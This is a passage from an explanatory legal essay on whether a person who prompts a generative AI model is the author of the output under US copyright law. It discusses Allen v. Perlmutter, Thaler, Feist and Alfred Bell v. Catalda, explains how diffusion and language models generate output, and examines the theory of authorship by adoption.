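# Prompt-writing and independent creation: when a person who prompts a generative AI model is the author of the output

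## The question, the technology and the case of Jason Allen

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to a prompt, usually a written description of what a person wants. Copyright is the set of exclusive rights, including the rights to copy and distribute, that the law gives to the author of an original work. No American court has yet directly decided whether the person who wrote the prompt is the author of the model's output. After reading more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that a prompt alone does not make someone an author.

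US law does not recognize a machine as an author, so if the prompter is not the author, nobody is. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author of a picture. The judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide how much direction a human must give when using AI as a tool, because Thaler had claimed to give none, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out.

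Material without an author has no copyright, and anyone may copy it. Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, won a prize in 2022 with an AI-generated image. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff’s Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, alleged that an artist in Australia had put the entire image into a new artwork, and that a seller on the online marketplace Etsy was offering reproductions. The Australian artist defended the new artwork on Facebook, writing, "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred." Under US law, that defence would hold for every part of the image that Allen did not author.

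A work is the thing copyright protects, such as a novel, a drawing, a song or a program. The Supreme Court said in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989) that a work's author is, as a general rule, "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The U.S. Copyright Office relies heavily on that sentence in its court brief against Allen, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). A work is fixed if it exists in some lasting form, such as a saved image file. A tune that someone hums once and nobody records is not fixed. Expression is the particular words, lines, sounds or shapes of a work. Copyright protects expression but not the idea behind it, so anyone may paint opera singers in space helmets as long as they don't copy someone else's protected painting of them.

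The work must also be original. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity.

Copyright begins when the author creates the work, without registration. But an owner generally has to register before suing for infringement, as Thaler's lawyers note in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, their online collection of filings. A registration certificate also gives the owner a presumption in court that the copyright is valid. This is why the main American disputes over prompting have been between artists and the Copyright Office, rather than between artists and people who copied their work.

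### How a prompt becomes an output

Much of the legal argument turns on how far a prompt determines what comes out, so the mechanics matter. Midjourney, the image generator Allen used, is a diffusion model. To train a model of this kind, engineers take a huge number of captioned pictures, add random speckle ("noise") to them, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate, from the spoiled picture and its caption, what noise they added. To generate a new picture, the system runs the same estimate with no picture underneath. In a typical system the steps are these:

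1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts them into lists of numbers. Phrases with related meanings get similar numbers.
2. A random number generator fills a grid with noise. It starts from a single number called the seed. The same seed gives the same noise every time, and another seed gives other noise.
3. The network takes the noisy grid and the encoded prompt and computes an estimate of the noise. The program subtracts part of that estimate from the grid.
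4. The program repeats the third step on what remains, often some dozens of times. The broad layout tends to settle in the early rounds and the fine detail in the late ones.
5. In many systems the grid is a compressed stand-in for the picture, and a decoder expands it into pixels at the end.

How strongly the prompt pulls on the result is itself a number. Many systems compute the noise estimate twice in each round, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and combine the two:

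estimate = e(empty) + w × [e(prompt) − e(empty)]

When w is 1, this is the estimate with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. In both cases the prompt influences every round of denoising, but the starting pattern is random, and the network's training determines what effect the prompt has.

A language model generates text one token at a time. It converts the prompt into tokens and computes a score for how well each token in its vocabulary would fit next. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a token with score s is exp(s/T) divided by the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens in the vocabulary, where T is a setting called temperature. If two tokens score 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the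 second at a temperature of 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, so a lower temperature makes the text more predictable. Because each token drawn becomes input for the next draw, one different word early on can change the rest of the passage.

The user writes the prompt, adjusts a few settings, and chooses which output to keep. The settings include the picture's proportions and rendering quality in Midjourney, the temperature in many language models, and the seed where the product offers it. The developer supplies the encoder and the network, whose internal numbers come from training. The random number generator supplies the noise or the draws. The user neither sees nor adjusts the individual noise estimates and token scores.

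On an unchanged system, the same prompt, settings and seed usually give the same or nearly the same output. This can be mistaken for control, but a user who changes the seed from 40 to 41 cannot know beforehand how the picture will change. After seeing a picture, the user can keep the seed fixed and change one word of the prompt to see what that word does.

Midjourney's own documentation shows how much the images from a single prompt can vary. The U.S. Copyright Office put before the court a page from it with twelve images for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All of them show a green ceramic jug in the form of an owl, but the shape of the jug, the shade of green and the owl's eyes differ. Midjourney also told its users that "anything you leave out will be randomized", and that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. A three-word prompt leaves far more open than a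 long one, so the owls show the variation near its widest. But even a long prompt can't describe everything in a complicated picture, and the system has to fill in the rest.

In the process described so far, each run starts from new noise. Newer models can also edit an existing image according to an instruction ("make the helmet gold"), ideally changing little else. Corrections can then accumulate, because the user can keep what is right and fix the rest. The government concedes the difference in a footnote to its brief, which says that Allen's case does not concern the models released from early 2025 that can edit images from plain-English instructions. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and at each stage he could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again.

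That last statement is a little too strong. The same brief describes a "variations" feature that let Allen pick one image and receive four more that resembled it in style and composition, so he had at least one way of building on a result he liked. From one text prompt to the next, he mostly carried over what he had learned about which words worked. Still, a ruling about the 2022 version of Midjourney may settle less than one would hope about the tools people use now.

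### Allen v. Perlmutter

By his own account, Allen began with a scene in mind: women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera on a grand stage, with an audience watching and a large round window to the outside. He entered a prompt, waited about a minute and got four pictures. He checked which parts of the prompt had taken effect, reworded it and ran it again. He says he did this at least 624 times. This process is called iterative prompting, and how much legal weight those rounds carry is one of the main disputes in the case.

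Allen estimated the time at 114.4 hours by multiplying 624 rounds by eleven minutes each, one to generate and an average of ten to review. The estimate leaves out the time he spent composing the prompts. He then worked on the image he had chosen in two other programs. He used Adobe Photoshop to fix flaws and, according to the complaint, to add elements, and Gigapixel AI to upscale the image, or raise its resolution. In the complaint, the upscaling comes before the Photoshop work. According to the government's brief, he first upscaled the image in Midjourney, then edited it in Photoshop, then upscaled it again in Gigapixel.

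The result, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to the design magazine BluPrint, Allen had told the fair that AI was involved, but the judges did not know this and said afterwards that the image would have won anyway. The win made national news. When Allen applied for copyright registration on 21 September 2022, he named himself as sole author and did not mention AI, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026). The examiner already knew about the image from the news and asked how he had made it, including which exact prompts he had used.

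Allen would not hand over his prompts. He said only that they covered the subject, genre, tone, use of color, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the image should be. Disclosing the wording, his side told the Office, "could have the effect of explaining a magic trick". The record in the leading American case on whether a prompter is an author therefore contains no prompts, and nobody can compare the last one with the picture to see how much of the image it specified. This weakens Allen's case more than the government's, since he claims that his words determined the image, but the government also has to argue from other people's prompts, like the owl pitchers.

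The Office refused registration three times. The examiner first refused it on 13 December 2022. Allen asked for reconsideration in January 2023, and the Office refused again on 6 June. He asked again in July, and the Review Board, the Office's last level of appeal, issued the final refusal on 5 September 2023. The Board refused because the image contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material and Allen would not disclaim it (exclude it from his claim in the application). The Office had been willing to consider registering his own edits if he excluded the AI-generated material.

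On 26 September 2024 Allen sued the Office and its head, Shira Perlmutter, in the federal district court in Colorado. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a running list of coverage, gives the judge as William J. Martinez. It also records that in April 2025 Allen took on a new lawyer, who also represents Thaler. Allen says that the machine made nothing without him, whereas Thaler said that his picture was made by the machine alone.

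The suit rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal courts review agency decisions and limits what the judge can decide. In principle, he works from the record the Office had, and he may set the refusal aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. Allen takes this to mean that the court should consider both the law and the facts of his case afresh. The government replies that the meaning of "author" may be for the court to decide, but the Office's findings of fact stand if substantial evidence supports them. It counts the degree of control that Midjourney gave its users among those findings. On the government's view, the judge could uphold the refusal even if he would have weighed the evidence differently. The government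 also says that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to the Office for reconsideration and cannot order it to register the image.

Allen moved for summary judgment, a decision without trial, on 25 August 2025. He argues that the law requires very little creativity, that photographers are authors although a camera does the recording, and that accident has always been part of making art, as IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports. He adds that the Office has never accused him of copying the image from another work. The government responded on 16 January 2026 with a cross-motion for judgment in its own favor, in which it said that the Office had never found the image lacking in creativity. Since neither copying nor creativity is in dispute, the remaining question is whether the expression in the image came from Allen.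 The government says that he supplied ideas and Midjourney turned them into a picture.

Allen filed his reply on 27 February 2026, which completed the briefing. In May, IP & Media Law Updates predicted that the ruling would be the first to directly address how much human direction is enough for copyright in AI-assisted work. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when the firm Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December 2026.

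## What "independent creation" means

"Independent creation" can mean that a person did not copy the work, but it can also mean that the work came from the person who claims it. Someone can pass one test and fail the other. Allen points out that the Copyright Office never accused him of copying his picture from another work, which would help him a great deal if only the first test applied.

### Feist v. Rural

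The U.S. Supreme Court case *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) was a dispute over telephone books. Rural ran the telephone service in part of northwest Kansas, and state rules required it to publish a directory every year. Its white pages listed about 7,700 subscribers alphabetically, with their towns and numbers. Feist published directories for larger regions, and the one in the case covered 11 telephone service areas. Feist offered to pay the local telephone company in each area for its listings, and only Rural refused.

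Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Its staff checked several thousand of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 of the 46,878 listings in the finished book were identical to Rural's. Four of those were for subscribers Rural had invented to catch copying.

Feist had clearly copied, but to win, Rural also had to show that what Feist copied was original to Rural. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, said the first half of the originality test is that the work was "independently created by the author ...". She took the test from the Constitution, which lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", and from an 1884 decision that defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". Congress cannot drop the test because it comes from the Constitution.

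O'Connor then examined the white pages. The names, towns and numbers were facts that Rural had reported rather than created, much as a census taker does not create the population figures. The alphabetical order was not creative, even if it might "technically speaking, owe its origin to Rural". Rural's choice of what to list was too obvious to count as creative, and O'Connor added in passing that state law may have required that choice. All nine justices agreed that Rural should lose.

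### Two meanings in one phrase

O'Connor's definition includes both meanings. "Created by the author" means that the work came from this person (the origin sense), and the parenthesis means that the person did not take it from someone else's work (the non-copying sense).

For most of copyright's history, lawyers rarely had to distinguish between not copying a work and creating it oneself. If a poet writes a poem by hand, the words came either from the poet or from something the poet had read or heard, so ruling out copying shows that the words are the poet's own. *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2023) notes that the phrase "independent creation" usually comes up when someone accused of copying answers, in effect, "I created it on my own."

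That reasoning works only if the words in a poem must have come from either the person who claims it or an earlier poem. A generative model's computation is a third possible source.

Rural's listings show that something can be independently created in one sense but not the other. Rural had not copied its subscribers' names from another work, since people supplied them when they applied for a telephone, but the names still did not originate with Rural. The telephone numbers did, because Rural assigned them itself, yet the U.S. Supreme Court treated them as facts too. O'Connor did not discuss this, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that causing a thing to exist is not always enough to make someone its author.

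### Keats's ode, written twice

Neither sense requires a work to be new. The classic illustration comes from *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936), in which the owners of a play, *Dishonored Lady*, sued to stop a film called *Letty Lynton*. The film company submitted many older works that contained the same dramatic incidents. Learned Hand, a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, replied that patents require novelty but copyright does not. He wrote that if "by some magic" a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" composed it anew, he would be an author and could stop other people from copying his poem, though they could still copy Keats's.

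The two poems match word for word, but the law treats them differently because of how each came to exist. Nobody can tell whether a work is an independent creation just by looking at it, which is why the examiner asked Allen how he had made his picture. The rule also limits the second poet's copyright. As Hand pointed out, an author who gets a copyright even though others came first has no complaint if someone later arrives at the same thing without copying. O'Connor used a simpler version of the example in *Feist*, with two poets who write identical poems in ignorance of each other. The same reasoning would apply if two strangers got the same output from a model.

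The man in Hand's story creates independently in both senses, since he has never known the ode and he composes it himself. Suppose instead that he asks a friend for a poem about a Greek vase, and the friend writes the ode, though neither of them has ever read Keats. The man has copied nothing, but he hasn't composed anything, and the friend is the author. A person who asks a model for the poem is in the same position as that man, at least as far as copying goes, but there is no friend who could be the author.

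### Creativity and effort

Originality requires minimal creativity as well as independent creation, and a work can meet one requirement without the other. Rural alphabetized its telephone listings itself, but the arrangement was not creative. A plagiarized sonnet may be very creative, but the plagiarist did not create it independently.

This matters because the creativity requirement is so easy to meet that a prompter's case can look stronger than it is. Bishop (2026), in a friend-of-the-court brief written for Thaler's Supreme Court case, accepted that copyright needs human creativity but said that "the tiniest amount will suffice." That is about right as a reading of *Feist*. But under *Feist*, copyright covers only the parts of a work that are original to its author, so the creativity has to be in the thing the person wants to protect. A little creativity in a prompt may be enough for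 a copyright in the prompt, but it doesn't follow that the prompter has a copyright in the output.

Effort alone doesn't make a work original. Before *Feist*, some courts protected directories as a reward for the labor of compiling them, a theory lawyers called "sweat of the brow". In 1922 the New York appeals court wrote that a man who walks through a town noting down its inhabitants, with their jobs and street numbers, "acquires material of which he is the author." O'Connor rejected this theory in *Feist*, writing that "copyright rewards originality, not effort." Allen's estimated 114 hours are therefore at most evidence that he made choices, and those choices must still be visible in the picture.

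### Human authorship and the Thaler case

The rule that an author must be human is also a separate condition. It concerns what kind of being can be an author, whereas independent creation concerns whether a particular claimant is the author of the work. A plagiarized novel, for example, has a human author, but that author is not the plagiarist. The two conditions are easy to confuse in disputes about AI, and people sometimes cite the *Thaler* decision, which is about the human-author rule, as if it had settled the question of independent creation.

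In 2019 Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture that his Creativity Machine had made, and described it as "Created autonomously by machine". When the Copyright Office refused, he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the law should not require any. He did not say that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI" until he got to court. The trial judge, Beryl Howell, would not consider this claim because it contradicted the application that the Office had ruled on. In the 2023 opinion, reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Howell wrote that AI would raise "challenging questions" about how much human input makes a user an author, but that Thaler's case was "not nearly so complex".

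The appeals court agreed with Howell. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* rests on the wording of the Copyright Act as a whole. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, certain rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and an owner has to sign to transfer the copyright. None of this makes sense for a machine, and the Act refers to machines only as things that authors use. Thaler objected that companies count as authors of what their employees make. Millett answered that under the Act an employer "is considered the author", which gives the employer the copyright in a work that a human still has to create.

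Naming a human as the author does not guarantee that the Office will register a work made with AI. Millett wrote that the author must be human, "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence", and not the machine. *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, took this to mean that the rule would have little practical effect, because applicants could name the person who used the AI. But Millett also noted that the Office had rejected applications that named a human, and called disagreements about how much the AI had contributed "neither here nor there". Allen's application was one that the Office refused even though he named himself.

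Thaler argued on appeal that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. Millett did not reach that argument because Howell had found that Thaler gave it up before the Office, and Thaler contested that finding in only one sentence of his brief. Millett also left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. The originality requirement in *Feist* is therefore more secure than the human-author rule in *Thaler*, which Congress could try to change by amending the Act.

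When Thaler asked the Supreme Court to take the case, the government's lawyers opposed him partly by stressing that the lower courts had decided little, because he had disclaimed any contribution to the work. Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, also said that owning the machine might make him the owner of the physical prints it produced, but that copyright goes to the author. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case left the ruling standing without the justices addressing it. The refusal doesn't decide whether prompters can be authors.

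### David Guetta's verse

Fenwick and Jurcys think that prompters can be authors, and they discuss independent creation directly. Their example is the French DJ David Guetta. In February 2023, Guetta posted a concert clip in which a voice that sounded like the rapper Eminem's performed a line about "future rave", a kind of dance music associated with Guetta. He had typed "Write a verse in the style of Eminem about the Future Rave" into one AI website, used another to produce the voice, and combined the result with music. He said he had made it as a joke and would not release it.

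Laid out step by step, the argument for Guetta runs roughly as follows:

1. A work is independently created if it comes from a human being. (Fenwick and Jurcys cite a 1951 appeals decision, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, which said that an original work "owes its origin" to its author.)
2. Guetta "and no one else" came up with the prompts.
3. The output does not come from nowhere. Somebody has to type a prompt, and often has to revise it many times.
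4. People have always used tools. Leonardo had a palette, and Guetta normally works with a computer, turntables and records.
5. A generative model differs from these tools in how much it does, and not in kind.
6. So Guetta has a strong case that he meets the requirement.

In the last step of their argument, Fenwick and Jurcys are careful to say only that the prompts "contributed to" an independent creation. They also don't think everyone who types a prompt should get full protection. Where a human has done very little, they accept that the copyright should be narrow and that a stricter approach may be right. They would rather have courts decide the hard cases one at a time than have a rule that excludes artists who work with AI.

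The second, third and fourth steps seem true. The argument depends mostly on the fifth, which Fenwick and Jurcys partly undermine themselves. Earlier in the paper, they write that the "(nearly) complete delegation of the act of generation" to software sets Guetta's case apart, and that Guetta did not know specifically what he would get. A painter using a palette, by contrast, decides where every stroke goes.

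Even if the difference is only one of degree, that doesn't settle whether Guetta is an author. Creativity is also a matter of degree, and Rural still didn't have enough of it. A brush and a language model may well be on the same scale, with authorship ending somewhere between them.

### From "the prompt is mine" to "the output is mine"

There is also a gap between the second step and the sixth. The prompt is Guetta's, but he can have a copyright in the verse only if the verse also comes from him. The clip includes the line "This is the future rave sound; I'm getting off the underground." The subject and the imitation of Eminem come from the prompt, but the rhyme of "sound" with "underground" and the idea of getting off the underground do not.

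One way to check is to run the same prompt through a language model twice, which will usually produce two different verses. The prompt can't explain the differences between them, because it was the same both times. It may explain what they have in common, which is likely to be mostly the subject and the style. Even with a fixed seed, which verse came out would still depend on the seed and on the numbers inside the trained model, and Guetta chose none of those numbers for the words they would produce.

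This check has limits. It shows which features the prompt left open, but courts have sometimes let authors claim features they never planned. A very detailed prompt would leave much less open than Guetta's twelve words did, and a prompt that contained the whole verse would leave almost nothing open. It is also disputed whether the features a prompt does settle are expression or only ideas. Guetta also combined the words and voice with music, so he may have a copyright in parts of the finished piece even if he has none in the verse. The check does show that writing a prompt doesn't automatically make someone the author of the output, so that claim needs some further argument.

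Fenwick and Jurcys also stress that the software gave Guetta something new, which "was not simply a copy of anything that already existed". If so, Guetta passes the non-copying half of the test. But that rules out only an earlier verse as the source, and doesn't show that the verse came from Guetta.

Courts have already considered works that nobody copied but that had no human author, or only a partial one. Howell's opinion, in the CALI chapter, cites several. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an appeals court refused copyright to a cultivated garden because, although a person had initially planned where the plants would go, its form came from the forces of nature. If a prompt is like the planting plan and generation is like the growing, the case looks bad for prompters, though plants keep changing after the gardener has finished and a saved picture does not.

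*Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) is more favorable to people who prompt. It concerned a book said to contain the words of celestial beings. The court held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, but that the book was "at least partially the product of human creativity" because a group of people had chosen and worded the questions put to the beings, then selected and arranged the answers. Writing questions for a source one does not control is about as close to prompting as the older cases come. But the court counted the questions together with the selection and arrangement, and someone who asks one question and keeps the whole answer has contributed only the question.

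### "And no one else"

A better argument for Guetta than the one about tools works by elimination, and Fenwick and Jurcys come near it when they say that the prompts came from him "and no one else". *Thaler* rules out the machine as the verse's author. The developers of the software had never heard of Guetta's project, and the songwriters whose lyrics may have gone into the training data did not write this verse. Guetta is the only person who wanted the verse and did something to bring it about, so if anyone is its author, he is. Fenwick and Jurcys say that a main purpose of the independent-creation requirement is to make sure that a human had an idea and created something, and they think there is always such a person when people use these tools.

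In 1978, a congressional commission on copyright and new technology reported that a computer is "an inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. Millett quoted the passage in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* to show that machines are not authors. If the description also holds for generative models, their output must come from a person, and the user is an obvious candidate. But it fits the computers of 1978 much better than it fits a program that draws its words at random. It also leaves open whether the person directing the computer is the user or the programmer.

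The larger problem is that, under US law, a work can have no author. The Copyright Office's manual, which Sauer and colleagues quote, lists examples, including works "produced by nature, animals, or plants" and works from a machine that runs "randomly or automatically" without creative input from a human. Howell made a related point when rejecting Thaler's various theories of why he should own his picture, which Howell wrote "put the cart before the horse". Who has the best claim to a copyright matters only if the copyright exists, and a picture with no author has none.

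*Feist* shows this. Rural had a much better claim to the listings than Feist did, because Rural had gathered them and Feist had copied them, including subscribers Rural had made up. The Court still gave Rural no copyright in the listings, so Feist was free to use them. A verse is not a list of facts, so the case does not prove that nobody wrote Guetta's verse. But it does mean that to claim authorship, Guetta needs a stronger argument than that nobody else wrote it.

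## Alfred Bell v. Catalda and the adoption of accidents

Fenwick and Jurcys cite *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, which may offer Guetta a stronger argument than the one they take from it. In that decision, a federal judge wrote that an author can claim copyright in something that happened by accident. If so, it may not matter that a prompter can't foresee what a model will produce, as long as the prompter looks at the result and accepts it. This idea is usually called authorship by adoption.

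### Eight mezzotints

Alfred Bell & Co., a British print dealer, ordered eight mezzotints from three engravers. A mezzotint is an engraving that can imitate the soft tones of an oil painting. All eight reproduced famous paintings, such as Gainsborough's *Blue Boy*, that were old enough that anyone could copy them. An American dealer, Catalda Fine Arts, then sold color lithographs of the same pictures. Catalda and its printer had photographed Bell's prints rather than the paintings. They could lawfully have worked from the paintings, but that would have meant transporting cameras, getting permission from galleries and, in some cases, entering enemy territory in wartime, according to the trial judge in *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc.* (Smith, 1947).

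Smith described how an engraver makes a mezzotint:

1. The engraver drags a toothed tool across a copper plate in many directions until the whole surface is rough.
2. The engraver traces the outlines of the painting onto the plate from a photograph.
3. With a hand tool, the engraver scrapes the picture into the rough surface. The depth of the scraping controls light and shade.
4. The engraver takes trial prints and alters the plate until the result is satisfactory.
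5. Someone, usually a printer following a color sample, inks the plate by hand before each print.

The subject, composition and colors come from the painter, so the engraver's contribution is mostly in the scraping. A scraper can't reproduce brushstrokes, and the engraver has to judge how deeply to scrape to get the painting's effect in another medium. Smith compared three mezzotints of the *Blue Boy* and two of a portrait by Nattier, and found that the clearest differences were in the faces. He concluded that no two engravers could produce identical interpretations of the same painting.

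The inking also made the colors vary slightly from one print to the next. Smith still regarded all the prints from one plate as the same work because they carried the same interpretation by the engraver, and he ruled for Bell.

### What Judge Frank decided

The defendants appealed, arguing that the Constitution requires a copyrighted work to show the kind of ingenuity that a patent requires. Judge Jerome Frank, writing for the appeals court in New York, thought they had misunderstood the word "original". In copyright, according to his opinion in *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al* (1951), it means that the work "owes its origin" to the author. The word can also mean startling or novel, but it doesn't mean that in a phrase like "original package". The first Congress had let people copyright maps, which don't have to be unique.

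An author therefore needs to contribute only something more than a "merely trivial" variation, something recognizably "his own." The engravers had done that. The Copyright Act of the time expressly allowed copyright in new "versions" of old works, and Frank held that the mezzotints were versions that "originated" with the engravers. The court upheld the judgment against the defendants with one small change to the accounting.

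Frank also repeated an earlier judge's remark that originality "means little more than a prohibition of actual copying." Taken by itself, the remark would help prompters a great deal, because it nearly replaces the origin sense of independent creation with the non-copying sense. The difference between the two senses didn't matter in 1951, because everyone knew who had scraped the plates. The remark has also been incomplete since *Feist*, which requires a work to have some creativity.

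Bell owned the copyrights, but it had only ordered the prints. An order for a mezzotint of the *Blue Boy* is the closest thing in the case to a prompt, but both judges found originality in the engravers' work rather than in the order.

### Bad eyesight and a clap of thunder

Frank wrote that there was evidence that the engravers had neither intended to imitate the paintings nor done so. That was enough to decide the point, but he added that the copyrights would be valid even if the engravers had departed from the paintings inadvertently. A copyist's "bad eyesight or defective musculature", or the shock of a clap of thunder, might produce enough of a difference. When a variation arises this way, "the 'author' may adopt it as his and copyright it."

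In his notes, Frank retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right. The painter threw a sponge in a rage, and the splash produced the foam. Frank also mentioned mistakes in translations and the discovery of the x-ray. He cited no case in which a court had upheld a copyright in an accident. The closest he cited were patent cases about lucky inventions, which is awkward in an opinion that begins by distinguishing copyrights from patents. His own court had left the question open in *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales* (1945), observing how hard it would be to tell "what is intended and what inadvertent in the work of genius."

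The holding of a case is the reasoning the court needed to reach its result. Any other reasoning is dictum, which later courts may follow but don't have to. On Frank's account of the facts, the thunder passage is dictum, because the engravers meant to depart from the paintings and he was discussing what would have happened if their departures had been unintentional.

The trial opinion makes this less clear. Smith found that the engravers "attempted faithfully to reproduce" the paintings and weren't trying to alter or improve them. If he was right, probably nobody intended the three Blue Boys to have different faces, and Bell won its case on something close to an unintended variation. Still, the engravers meant to make each scrape, though they may not have intended the difference that all the scrapes would make together. A scrape caused by thunder is more accidental, since the engraver didn't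 mean to make it at all.

### Uncle Sam and the Toyota models

Later courts made it harder to get a copyright in a reproduction. In 1974 Jeffrey Snyder had a Hong Kong firm copy an antique cast-iron money box in which Uncle Sam drops a coin into a carpetbag. The copy was plastic and nine inches tall instead of eleven. The eagle on its base held leaves instead of arrows, because the arrows "did not reproduce well in plastic" at the smaller size. Snyder registered a copyright, and US customs began to stop a competitor's money boxes at the border.

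The competitor sued, and nine judges of Frank's old court heard the appeal. Six agreed that Snyder's copyright was probably invalid. In *L. Batlin & Son, Inc. v. Jeffrey Snyder*, Oakes (1976) quoted Frank's "merely trivial" test with approval but said that a reproduction needs "at least some substantial variation", more than the kind of change that might occur when someone moves a work into a different medium. Otherwise, Oakes wrote, "mischievous copiers" could use tiny changes to monopolize works that belong to everyone. The three dissenters thought that Snyder's changes met the low standard in *Alfred Bell*.

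Smith had based Bell's copyright on the engravers' treatment of the paintings in another medium, so the two decisions are a little hard to reconcile. Oakes reconciled them by citing the skill involved. The mezzotints had taken "great labour and talent", a phrase Frank had quoted from a textbook, while the Hong Kong model had taken about two days. That distinction looks weaker since *Feist*, under which labor doesn't count toward originality. A better distinction is that the engravers' choices are visible in the faces, while most of Snyder's changes made the bank cheaper or easier to produce.

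Under *Batlin*, an accident would have to change a reproduction substantially before anyone could claim it. The mold left visible lines on the plastic Uncle Sam, which presumably nobody wanted. Snyder claimed differences in the hat, the bow tie and the hairline, but did not claim the mold lines.

Unlike *Alfred Bell*, *Meshwerks v. Toyota* comes from the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Colorado, so it matters more to Allen. Meshwerks, a Utah company, made digital wire-frame models of Toyota's cars for advertising. Its staff covered each vehicle with a grid of tape, measured the grid with a mechanical arm, and adjusted the lines on screen by hand. This took 80 to 100 hours per vehicle, and the company said about 90 percent of the data points in the finished models came from the handwork.

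In *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.*, Gorsuch (2008), now a Supreme Court justice, called Meshwerks's digital models of Toyota cars "(very good) copies" and refused them copyright protection. The models showed the cars alone, with no choices about lighting, angle or background. A photographer who makes such choices can protect only the "incremental contribution", and Meshwerks had made none. Its staff had positioned almost every line on the screen, but the design was still Toyota's.

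Gorsuch also relied on the parties' purpose, which was to copy the cars, whereas Frank had said that the engravers' intentions made no difference. The two views are closer than they sound, because Gorsuch added that an accidental or spontaneous artist doesn't lose protection for not having meant to make art. He treated intention as evidence of whether something is a copy.

Neither decision rules out Allen's claim, because he was not reproducing an existing object. But both treat *Alfred Bell* as a case about what a person adds to something that came from elsewhere, and both limit the copyright to that addition.

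### The argument for prompters

The literature on AI cites *Alfred Bell* to support some prompters' claims to authorship. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) accepts that some outputs have no copyright but argues that "not every user is a spectator to AI generation." It quotes Frank's sentence about adoption in support of users who write elaborate prompts to get particular aesthetic effects. Those users have already done a good deal of designing, so adoption only has to cover what they did not foresee.

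Allen needs adoption to do more, because he doesn't claim that his prompts specified every visual element. He argued in his motion that "[a]ccidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability", and that an artist may "select and 'adopt' outcomes entirely out of his control as his own." Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A feature of a work can be original although nobody intended it.
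2. An author who comes upon such a feature may adopt it.
3. A prompter can't predict the output in detail, but looks at it and accepts it.
4. The prompter has therefore adopted the output and is its author.

Unintended features can be original. If only intended features counted, a court would have to ask a painter which drips were deliberate, and the painter might not know. Prompters also accept features they did not predict.

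But Frank's rule assumes an author who is already making the work. His copyist was engraving a plate when the thunder came, and the rule lets him claim the resulting change as his own. A prompter can rely on the rule only if the prompter is already the one making the picture, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

Allen could reply that Frank put "author" in quotation marks, which suggests that the copyist became the author of the variation only by adopting it. Adoption would then create authorship, and a prompter wouldn't need to be an author beforehand. But the quotation marks don't seem to mean much, because Frank also uses them elsewhere in the opinion, for instance where he says that the "author" must contribute more than a trivial variation.

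The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers authorship by adoption, which some commenters had proposed. It concludes that adopting an AI output is not enough by itself to give anyone a copyright in it. The Office relied partly on Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argue that if someone could become an author by adopting a finished work without having helped to give it physical form, the law would recognize the wrong author and give adopters rights in ideas. They would accept even an indirect or inadvertent role in making the work, so the startled engraver meets their test.

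Another law professor, Daniel Gervais, gave the Office the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, and finds one in a gallery. Finding it doesn't make that person its author. The example is a good argument against the idea that recognizing what one wanted is enough. It describes prompting less well, because the painting already existed, while Allen's picture did not exist until he asked for it.

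### The government's answer in Allen's case

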